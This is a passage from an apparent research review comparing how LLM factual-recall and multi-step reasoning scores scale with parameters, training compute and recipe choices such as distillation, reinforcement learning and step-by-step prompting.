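Smith and colleagues tested recall by asking 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million publications, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. A verification service looked up each reference and compared its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with the real record. The researchers multiplied the accuracy of these details by a relevance rating to get a quality score between 0 and 1. Human reviewers checked the service and found that it accepted no invented references but failed to confirm 17 real ones. One of the researchers co-founded the service, so the study excluded that person's ratings when calculating the service's accuracy.

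Among 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, average quality rose with the logarithm of parameter count (R² = 0.794). The models ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Llama models were consistently above the fitted line, while Gemma and Qwen models were below it. Some models with the same number of parameters differed in quality by as much as 0.23. A tenfold increase in size raised quality by a similar amount, 0.22 to 0.24, in three of the four families, so differences in training could matter as much as a tenfold difference in size.

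Smith and colleagues then fitted the 384 combinations of model and topic with a formula that includes the number of publications on the topic, S, and the model's parameters in billions, P:

quality = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)))

According to the formula, ten times as many publications on a topic has the same effect on quality as roughly doubling the model's size (0.46 / 1.48 = 0.31 orders of magnitude). A model needs about 40 billion parameters to reach a quality of 0.5 on climate change, and more than 1 trillion on rural school dropout. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the fit has 405 billion parameters.

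Model size alone explains 42% of the variance in this fit, and topic frequency another 18%. The R² of 0.794 is higher because it comes from averages over all 24 topics, which remove the differences between topics and much of the noise. The models are the same in both cases, so how closely recall appears to follow size depends heavily on how much the results are averaged first.

The researchers attribute the formula to interference between stored facts. A network represents more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and recalling one partly activates others. More parameters reduce the overlap, and more mentions of a fact strengthen its signal. The data are consistent with this account, but other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

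The papers that models recalled correctly provide more direct evidence for the role of frequency. The median paper recalled by Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, a tenfold increase in size lowered the median by a factor of about 2.2. This is much less than the factor of 17 in the simple storage argument, but the two aren't directly comparable. Citations are only a rough measure of how often training text mentions a paper, and a model asked for ten references can list famous ones even if it also knows obscure ones.

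Li found a similar relation with Wikipedia page views. Across 78 questions, the logarithm of a subject's page views had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. But models didn't know every fact about famous subjects. For subjects with pages in at least 16 languages, they got questions about names right 73% of the time but questions about founding years only 47% of the time. Text about a famous bridge often repeats its name but seldom gives the year it opened. The training data can therefore change which facts a model learns without changing how many it can store.

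### From parameters to compute

A close fit to parameters need not be an equally close fit to training compute. For a dense model, the usual formula gives

log₁₀ C = log₁₀ 6 + log₁₀ N + log₁₀ D

where D is the number of training tokens. If recall depended only on N, differences in D would move models left or right on a compute plot without changing their scores. When N and D vary independently, the result is

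R² with compute = R² with parameters × s_N² / (s_N² + s_D²)

where s_N and s_D are the standard deviations of log N and log D. With an s_N of 1 and an s_D of 0.5, an R² of 0.91 would fall to 0.73.

More text can also improve recall, because it mentions rare facts more often. With the same two standard deviations, compute would predict recall better than parameters if a tenfold increase in text improved recall at least about half as much as a tenfold increase in model size. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) calls a skill capacity-hungry if, at fixed compute, it benefits from a larger model and less text than would be best for predicting text in general, and data-hungry if it benefits from a smaller model and more text. The storage argument suggests that recall is capacity-hungry.

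Li's time trend gives a rough idea of how much the amount of training text matters. Suppose training sets grew 7.5-fold during the 33 months Li's sample covers, as Meta's did between Llama 2 and Llama 3. If text mattered as much as size, scores at fixed size would have risen by about 0.4 points per month, slightly above the top of Li's interval, 0.33. If text mattered half as much, the rise would have been about 0.2 points per month, which is consistent with the data. Text probably matters less than size, but we can't tell from the trend whether parameters or compute better predicts scores for dense models.

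Mixture-of-experts models provide a clearer test because their training compute depends on the active parameters, which are the ones each token passes through, while all their parameters can store facts. Among 41 such models, Li found an R² of 0.67 with total parameters and 0.41 with active parameters. Smith and colleagues also used total parameters when they added mixture-of-experts models to their plot, and found an R² of 0.712 across 28 models.

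Sturb and LawrenceC point out that part of the difference in Li's R² values is an artefact. Most of the models have between 10 billion and 40 billion active parameters, and this narrow range lowers R². In the earlier version of the study, the typical errors in predicting a model's size differed much less than the R² values, at a factor of 1.69 with active parameters and 1.49 with total parameters.

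A larger model can recall more facts than a smaller one despite taking less compute to train. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B has 32 billion parameters and uses all of them. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on about 15.5 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained Qwen3 32B on about 36 trillion, so Kimi K2 took less than half the compute. But it scored 69% on Li's test, compared with 47% for Qwen3 32B, even though only the Qwen model reasoned before answering.

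A comparison within the Qwen3 family holds total size nearly constant instead. Qwen3 30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but only about 3 billion active ones, so its training took about a tenth of the compute of the dense Qwen3 32B. It scored 44.8%, against 46.6% for Qwen3 32B. The whole difference comes from tier 3, where Qwen3 32B has a built-in advantage as the reference model. This pair is weaker evidence than it seems, because size made little difference among the dense Qwen3 models either, and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 42.2%.

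### Direct fits to compute

*Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian-language models with 160 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same 131 billion tokens. Their final accuracy on a general-knowledge quiz rose by 19.55 points per tenfold increase in parameters, with an R² of 0.975. The slope and R² are the same for compute under the usual formula, which makes training compute proportional to parameters when the number of tokens is fixed. Recall can therefore follow compute very closely when the data stay the same, though five models from one recipe can't show how much results scatter across recipes.

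When errors are measured in compute, the TriviaQA scores of Apple's fixed-recipe models tracked compute only slightly more closely than their GSM8K scores did. Some of recall's apparent advantage therefore disappears when the models all share a training recipe.

Nobody appears to have published a pooled fit of TriviaQA or SimpleQA scores against training compute. The closest substitutes use parameter count instead, and their results vary widely. One of them, *Beyond Questions* (2026), reports a correlation of 0.81 (R² of 0.66) between log total parameters and scores on another knowledge test across ten open-weight models.

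Differences in training data would probably further weaken a pooled fit to compute. Among the small models trained on 25 different corpora, the data accounted for nearly all the variation in TriviaQA scores, and larger models can differ in the same way. Llama 3 8B scored 43.8% on Li's test and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 34.4%, although Alibaba trained Qwen on more text, about 18 trillion tokens. Refusals don't explain the gap, since Qwen answered most tier 3 questions incorrectly instead of declining. At the average slope, the 9.4-point gap corresponds to 0.6 orders of magnitude in model size, so the choice of training text can affect recall as much as a fourfold increase in parameters.

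## Why multi-step reasoning scores depend more on the recipe

The idea that recall improves steadily while reasoning improves in jumps goes back to the 2022 paper that introduced BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from 450 authors. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), written by one of the 450, summarises the finding that performance improved gradually and predictably with scale on tasks that relied on knowledge or memorisation, but abruptly at particular scales on tasks with several steps or components, or with brittle scoring rules. An abrupt rise makes the curve steep, but doesn't by itself make models with equal compute scatter more around it.

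### Gradual and abrupt improvement in BIG-bench

The BIG-bench paper measured both patterns from the scores of successively larger models. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to the smaller of the two models. Then

linearity = I / root mean square of the changes

breakthroughness = I / root median square of the changes

where the changes are the differences in score between each model and the next larger one. If four models improve in equal steps, both measures are 3. In an example from Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The median change is 10 points, so breakthroughness is 85 / 10, or 8.5, while linearity falls to 2.1 because the one large change dominates the mean.

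Neither measure depends on how large the rise is. Scores of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 9% give the same two values as proportionally larger scores, so a small rise just above the floor can count as a breakthrough.

The result can also depend on the random seed used in training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models on counting and addition, changing only the seed at each size. At many sizes, the models split into one group that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training and another that could not. Some seeds therefore produced a smooth curve and others a sudden jump.

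Zhao and colleagues found a similar split on MMLU. They replaced the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random values 80 times and continued training each copy on a mixture with 10% MMLU-style questions. One group of copies ended near 0% because it failed to answer in the required format, while the other reached 25% or more. All copies of a model three times as large scored around the guessing level or above. So chance can add scatter near a threshold on a knowledge test as well as on arithmetic.

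Other analyses of BIG-bench only partly support the link between reasoning and abrupt improvement. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) sorted 210 tasks by hand and compared their keywords. Scores on tasks tagged as reasoning did not reliably improve more abruptly than scores on other tasks, and scores on many multi-step tasks stayed flat because no model could do them yet. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reported that scale greatly helped DeepMind's Gopher models on memorisation tasks but made little difference on mathematics and multi-step tasks.

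Naming chemical elements, one of the tasks where scores jump abruptly, relies mostly on recall. According to Berti and colleagues, its jump remained under partial-credit scoring, which removed the jumps on many other tasks. The 2022 keyword study also found that the MMLU subjects with the most abrupt jumps were in the humanities and social sciences, which depend heavily on facts.

*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared 12 gradual tasks with 6 abrupt ones during training. Scores on the abrupt tasks rose sharply once the models' perplexity, a measure of their error in predicting text, fell below 8. In the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap in perplexity between right and wrong options began to widen at the same point, so the jump did not come only from scoring answers as right or wrong. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*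 (2023) found that scores on abrupt tasks were harder to predict than scores on other tasks, but still partly predictable.

### What chaining explains

Suppose that a problem takes n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that errors are independent. If any error spoils the answer, then

score = p^n

Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 5 points to the score on one-step problems and 18 points on five-step problems. The last two columns of the table assume that p follows a logistic curve with a floor of zero and k = 2.

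| Steps | Score at p = 0.90 | Score at p = 0.95 | Gain, points | Span, orders of magnitude | Shift of the halfway point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 9 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 18 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 43% | 66% | 23 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 24 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Chaining steps narrows the span by at most 30%, from 4.39 / k for a single step towards 3.08 / k for very many. Beyond a few steps, a longer chain mainly shifts the curve to the right. Most of the difference between 5 and 18 points is because a model that gets 90% of single steps right is already near the top of the single-step curve, while its five-step score is still in the steep middle of its curve.

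Chaining steps also magnifies the effects of compute and recipe equally. Suppose that ten times the compute halves the error per step from 10% to 5%, and that a better recipe helps as much as 0.3 orders of magnitude more compute. The recipe then adds 1.9 points on the one-step test and 6.4 points on the five-step test. The five-step residual is more than three times as large in points, but it still corresponds to 0.3 orders of magnitude of compute because the five-step score also rises faster with compute.

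This holds for any smooth curve, because a small shift δ in effective compute changes the score by about δ × slope, and dividing by the slope gives δ again. With the same sample of models, R² on the rising part of the curve is also unchanged. Chaining steps can still lower R² indirectly, for example by leaving more models scoring at the floor.

For reasoning scores to scatter more in compute terms, some influences must act on reasoning in particular. If general differences between recipes produce a scatter of g on every benchmark and separate differences in reasoning add r, then

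scatter = √(g² + r²)

With g = 0.3 and r = 0.4, scatter rises from 0.3 to 0.5 orders of magnitude, and R² falls from 0.92 to 0.80 for models spread evenly over 3.5 orders of magnitude. Recall scores also have separate influences, such as how often the training text mentions rare facts, so reasoning scores scatter more only if r exceeds the scatter those influences add.

### How errors build up in practice

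Real models follow p^n only under some conditions. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested the formula with a task that needs no stored facts or planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models in the same family stayed accurate for more turns.

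Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with wrong ones, accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed well in long conversations without errors, but were still more likely to make a mistake after earlier ones. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

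Training a model to reason before answering stopped one error from leading to more, but making the model larger did not. The recipe can therefore affect multi-step scores separately from scale. The task tests accurate bookkeeping, so the result is weak evidence about a model's ability to find a solution method, which many mathematics problems also require.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and Hu, 2025) also found that accuracy fell faster than p^n predicts when models repeated one operation many times, such as replacing letters or adding integers. For every model and task studied, the paper rejected the hypothesis that errors are independent. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by contrast, a separate model call handled each move of a disk puzzle. The error rate per move stayed stable as the number of disks grew, probably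 because a separate call doesn't have to continue a long record of earlier mistakes.

Models can complete long chains more often than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on long sequences of dependent software requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when tested on each individually, which would imply a 35% chance of passing 20 in a row, but it passed 72.7% of the 20-segment tasks. Part of the gap comes from more lenient grading, since the long tasks did not check every intermediate result. Agents recovering from mistakes may also account for part of it.

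*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) compares accuracy on individual steps with the final score. Its benchmark has 100 generated Korean questions about dates and zodiac signs, which take up to five or seven steps. Son and colleagues tested 20 models and plotted the scores of 19 against the logarithm of compute. Final scores stayed near zero and then rose sharply as compute increased. A straight line fitted to the weaker models predicted the stronger models' accuracy at every intermediate step, but not at the last one. Because the last zodiac step is only a division, Son and colleagues attribute the jump to errors accumulated across steps.

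The published threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs seems to be more than ten times too high. Scores rise between EXAONE 3.5 32B and Qwen2.5-14B, which trained on 18 trillion tokens, about three times as many as EXAONE. The usual formula for training compute gives about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs for EXAONE and 1.5 × 10²⁴ for Qwen.

Scores for the models above the threshold also scatter widely. Llama 3.1 405B scored 12%, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 23% with roughly a tenth of the training compute. The standard error of each score is 3 or 4 points, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but compute didn't determine the order.

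### Training data for reasoning

Several parts of a recipe can improve reasoning without a matching increase in estimated training compute. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens treats them as follows:

| Influence | What pretraining compute includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical text in pretraining | its tokens, like any other text | its greater value for reasoning |
| Synthetic text in pretraining | its tokens | the computation of the model that wrote it |
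| Distillation during post-training | nothing | the fine-tuning, and the training and use of the stronger model |
| Reinforcement learning | nothing | the practice answers and the updates to the model |
| Reasoning before the answer | nothing | all the tokens the model writes when tested |
| Leaked questions in pretraining | a negligible number of tokens | the advantage of having seen the answers |

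The choice of pretraining text alone can have a large effect on reasoning scores. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) compared four models, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. Three had reasoning examples in their training mixture, and all three beat the fourth. The best gained 28.4% in mathematics and 9% in code. A smaller set of carefully selected examples helped only modestly, so quantity and variety mattered more than quality during pretraining. GSM8K scores in Apple's fixed-recipe series also depended heavily on the training data.

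For the same compute, the best balance between model size and amount of training text can also differ between reasoning and recall. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* tested this at nine compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, with models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters. At each budget, it compared models of different sizes by the probability they gave to the right answers on 19 datasets. Knowledge questions favoured larger models trained on less text, while code favoured smaller models trained on more.

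The best model size could have been larger for knowledge questions than for code because the training mixture was 58% factual documents and only 20% code. To test this, the researchers varied the share of code from about 11% to more than 80%, and the share of factual documents from 22% to 85%, at the smallest compute budget. Increasing either share raised the best model size for that skill. But at equal shares, the best size was still larger for knowledge questions, probably because facts are harder to compress.

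If this applies to reasoning generally, a small model trained on a lot of text would tend to score above the pooled curve for reasoning and below the one for recall. A larger model trained with the same compute on less text would do the reverse, so scores on both benchmarks would scatter. The data mixture also mattered more for code. Raising the share of code in the training data improved performance on code by more than moving to the next larger of the nine compute budgets, each about twice the previous one on average.

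The study uses code as a stand-in for reasoning, but some of its code tests mainly require completing familiar patterns. Its knowledge group includes SQuAD, which gives the model a passage containing the answer. The results are therefore stronger evidence of a difference between code and factual questions than of a general difference between reasoning and recall.

### Distillation from stronger models

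Distillation means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on two instruction-tuned models. They fine-tuned each on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions from a public collection, then tested it on SciReas, a suite drawn from ten science benchmarks, and on a harder subset of 1,260 questions.

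| Starting model | Worked solutions used | SciReas | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | none | 37.1% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | science and technology | 40.5% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | mathematics | 42.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | both | 42.8% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | none | 31.3% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | science and technology | 35.3% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | mathematics | 35.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | both | 38.6% | 16.5% |

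Each model would sit at the same point on the compute axis with or without fine-tuning. On the hard subset, the best version of each model gained 5 to 7 points, while the standard error of a score is about 1 point. Fine-tuning on mathematics solutions raised science scores at least as much as fine-tuning on science solutions did, which suggests that the models learned a way of working as well as particular facts.

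Reasoning models that other groups trained with different methods scored from 13.7% to 26.4% on the hard subset. Differences in the starting models could explain some of that range.

Distillation can give a student model the benefit of much more compute than its own training used. The fine-tuning itself adds too little compute to noticeably shift the student's position on a logarithmic axis. Counting the teacher's whole training run would shift it a long way, but one teacher can be used to train many students, and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them.

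### Working out an answer before giving it

A model that must answer immediately has to complete all the steps inside the network. If it can write out its working, it can use the text of each step in the next. An early example is the 2021 experiment in which a model lost most of its GSM8K score without written working. On BBH, written reasoning raised the score of Codex, an OpenAI model for code, from 56.6% to 73.9% in the 2022 study that selected the benchmark's 23 tasks.

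The effect of step-by-step prompting varies greatly between newer models. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems. With the standard prompt, Gemma 3 27B scored 46.7%, while Llama 3 8B, with about a third of the training compute, scored 54.8%. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemma rose to 85.3% and Llama only to 55.3%, which put Gemma 30 points ahead.

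On GSM8K, the same instruction changed Gemma's score by only 1 point, probably because the standard prompt already let the model write out its steps. So a leaderboard that gives every model the same prompt can measure step-by-step reasoning on one benchmark and the ability to answer without it on another.

Models' internal states also offer some evidence about why reasoning questions need the extra text. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the right option from a model's internal state before the model began to answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier's accuracy peaked 69 points above always guessing the most common answer on SciQ, a set of science questions, but only 11 points above it on MathQA. Two other tests differed only slightly, with gains of 22 points on a biomedical test and 18 on LogiQA, a logic test. The classifier may also miss information that the model stores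 in a more complicated form.

Newer models can spend far more computation on each answer. Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up many dictionary entries in a single turn and recorded the longest list each model got right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four entries when it answered directly, while its reasoning version, DeepSeek-R1, managed more than 100. If errors were independent, 80% accuracy on the whole task would require an error rate of at most 5.4% per step for four steps and at most 0.22% per step for 100.

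GPT-5 had the largest value, at 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models use different methods and amounts of reasoning, so these results can't be read as a ranking by training compute.

The same model can score differently depending on how much it reasons. Li and colleagues tested OpenAI models at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the models write before answering. High effort raised o3-mini's score on SciReas by 6.8 points, at about 5.8 times the cost per question. GPT-5 gained 3.0 points on the whole suite and 12.2 on the hard subset. The 12.2-point gain is inflated because the hard subset contains questions that o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained only 0.4 points on the suite and 2.3 on the hard subset, even with more than ten times the budget.

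Plotting every model at its highest setting wouldn't remove this source of scatter, because models differ in how well they use extra answer-time compute. A fit would need to include that compute as a second variable and let its effect vary by model.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that pass a check, such as matching a known number. It suits mathematics and code because a program can check many attempts. It can also help a model use facts it already stores, but it is an inefficient way to teach the model new ones.

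DeepSeek-R1's long chains come partly from this kind of training. But the experiment with versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B suggested that some of the apparent improvement in reasoning after such training may come from familiarity with the test.

In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to practical instructions with 5 to 15 steps, such as how to sell a share in an apartment. Their test has 7,000 goals, and a response fails if any omission or error would prevent the user from reaching the goal. Scores rose by more than 10 points in three models. Versions that started from better base models also ended up better, so pretraining still mattered.

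The same kind of judge model provided the reward and scored the test, which may inflate the gain. This 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human annotators 80.5% of the time. Chang and colleagues found no general decline on 12 other benchmarks and concluded that better formatting did not explain the improvement.

These results also suggest that chaining steps does not always make scores irregular. The test distinguished models ranging from those trained with about 10²¹ FLOPs to the strongest commercial ones, and scores rose clearly with model size and training stage. The questions require several correct steps, but the goals vary widely in difficulty, and most instructions still work with small differences in wording or order.

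### Leaked questions

A model can also score well because its training data contained the test. GSM8K was vulnerable because its questions and answers had been public since 2021. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems that matched GSM8K's style and difficulty. In the final version of their study, some models scored up to about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, while the strongest models showed little or no drop.

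Scores in Apple's series rise 28 points per tenfold increase in compute, so an 8-point advantage is equivalent to about 0.3 orders of magnitude of compute. That is enough to matter in a close fit, but it is much less than the 1.6 orders of magnitude between the two fixed recipes at the same GSM8K score. Leakage therefore can't explain most of the scatter on this benchmark.

Chang and colleagues measured the effect of leakage by adding their test material to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. Even with heavy exposure, the score rose by only 3 points. The effect could be larger on GSM8K, where a model can answer a question correctly by remembering one number. Memorised questions can also raise scores on factual tests, so leakage adds to r only when it affects reasoning benchmarks more.

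### Comparing knowledge and reasoning across 24 benchmarks

*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* compares knowledge and reasoning benchmarks across 16 models with about 2 billion to 30 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues classified eight benchmarks as mainly knowledge, including SciQ and TruthfulQA, and sixteen as mainly reasoning, including GSM8K, ARC and MMLU-Pro. They averaged each model's scores within the two groups and rescaled the averages so that the worst result was 0 and the best was 1.

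Within model families, knowledge scores rose more consistently with size, while reasoning scores often gained less and varied more. Asking models to reason step by step, however, raised reasoning scores for 14 of the 16 models, with a significant median gain of 0.036 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.008). Knowledge scores rose for 9 of the 16, with a median gain of only 0.001. Both findings fit the view that recall depends more on size and reasoning more on how the model works out its answer.

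The evidence on size is weaker than it first appears. Wang and colleagues cite the Gemma 3 family as an example of a large gain in knowledge and a modest one in reasoning. But averaging the published scores under the standard prompt gives nearly equal gains between the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter models:

| Gemma 3 model | Knowledge average | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 56% | 49% |
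| 12 billion parameters | 67% | 59% |
| 27 billion parameters | 71% | 64% |

Both averages rise by about 14 or 15 points. The knowledge gain looks larger in the published comparison because the rescaling divides each gain by the gap between the best and worst averages, which is about 37 points for knowledge and 59 for reasoning. The rescaled gains are roughly 0.40 for knowledge and 0.25 for reasoning.

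The Qwen2.5 family supports the original claim better. From 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, the knowledge average rises by about 21 points and the reasoning average by about 7. More than half of the knowledge gain comes from HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise false statements and accounts for three of the ten knowledge scores. The study doesn't report R² against training compute for either group, and Wang and colleagues caution that larger models also differ in architecture, data and tuning.

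### Benchmarks that mix recall and reasoning

How the benchmarks are grouped could change the result, because many require both knowledge and reasoning. Wang and colleagues count MMLU-Pro as reasoning, while the study of attainable boundaries treated it as knowledge-heavy. Wang and colleagues also found no significant difference between the groups in one measure of activity in the models' lower layers (p = 0.19), which depended strongly on how each prompt ended.

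Li and colleagues offer evidence that missing knowledge limits reasoning scores. They extracted short factual statements from a strong model's solutions and added them to the questions. Ordinary instruction-tuned models given these statements beat reasoning-tuned versions that were not given them by at least 10%. The reasoning-tuned models also improved when given the statements.

Some of the statements helped even when the tested model already had the facts stored. Reasoning-tuned models seemed better at retrieving the relevant facts, so a recipe intended to improve reasoning can also improve recall. But choosing the relevant facts is part of solving a problem, so the experiment may supply some of the reasoning along with the knowledge and overstate how much performance depends on stored knowledge.

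Benchmarks don't divide neatly into two groups in larger samples of models either. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis of 1,186 models on the first Open LLM Leaderboard and 4,569 on the second. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the sudden transition expected of an emergent ability, although many curves were wavy. On the second leaderboard, BBH, which covers varied reasoning tasks, and GPQA, which covers specialist science, were the most closely tied to the other tests, while mathematics scores were more independent.

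Recall can also have thresholds. In another experiment that Berti and colleagues cite, researchers mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. Models suddenly began to learn the biographies as either model size or the share of biographies increased, even when the researchers measured prediction error instead of right answers. Recall curves on tests such as TriviaQA may therefore be smooth because they average over facts that vary widely in rarity.
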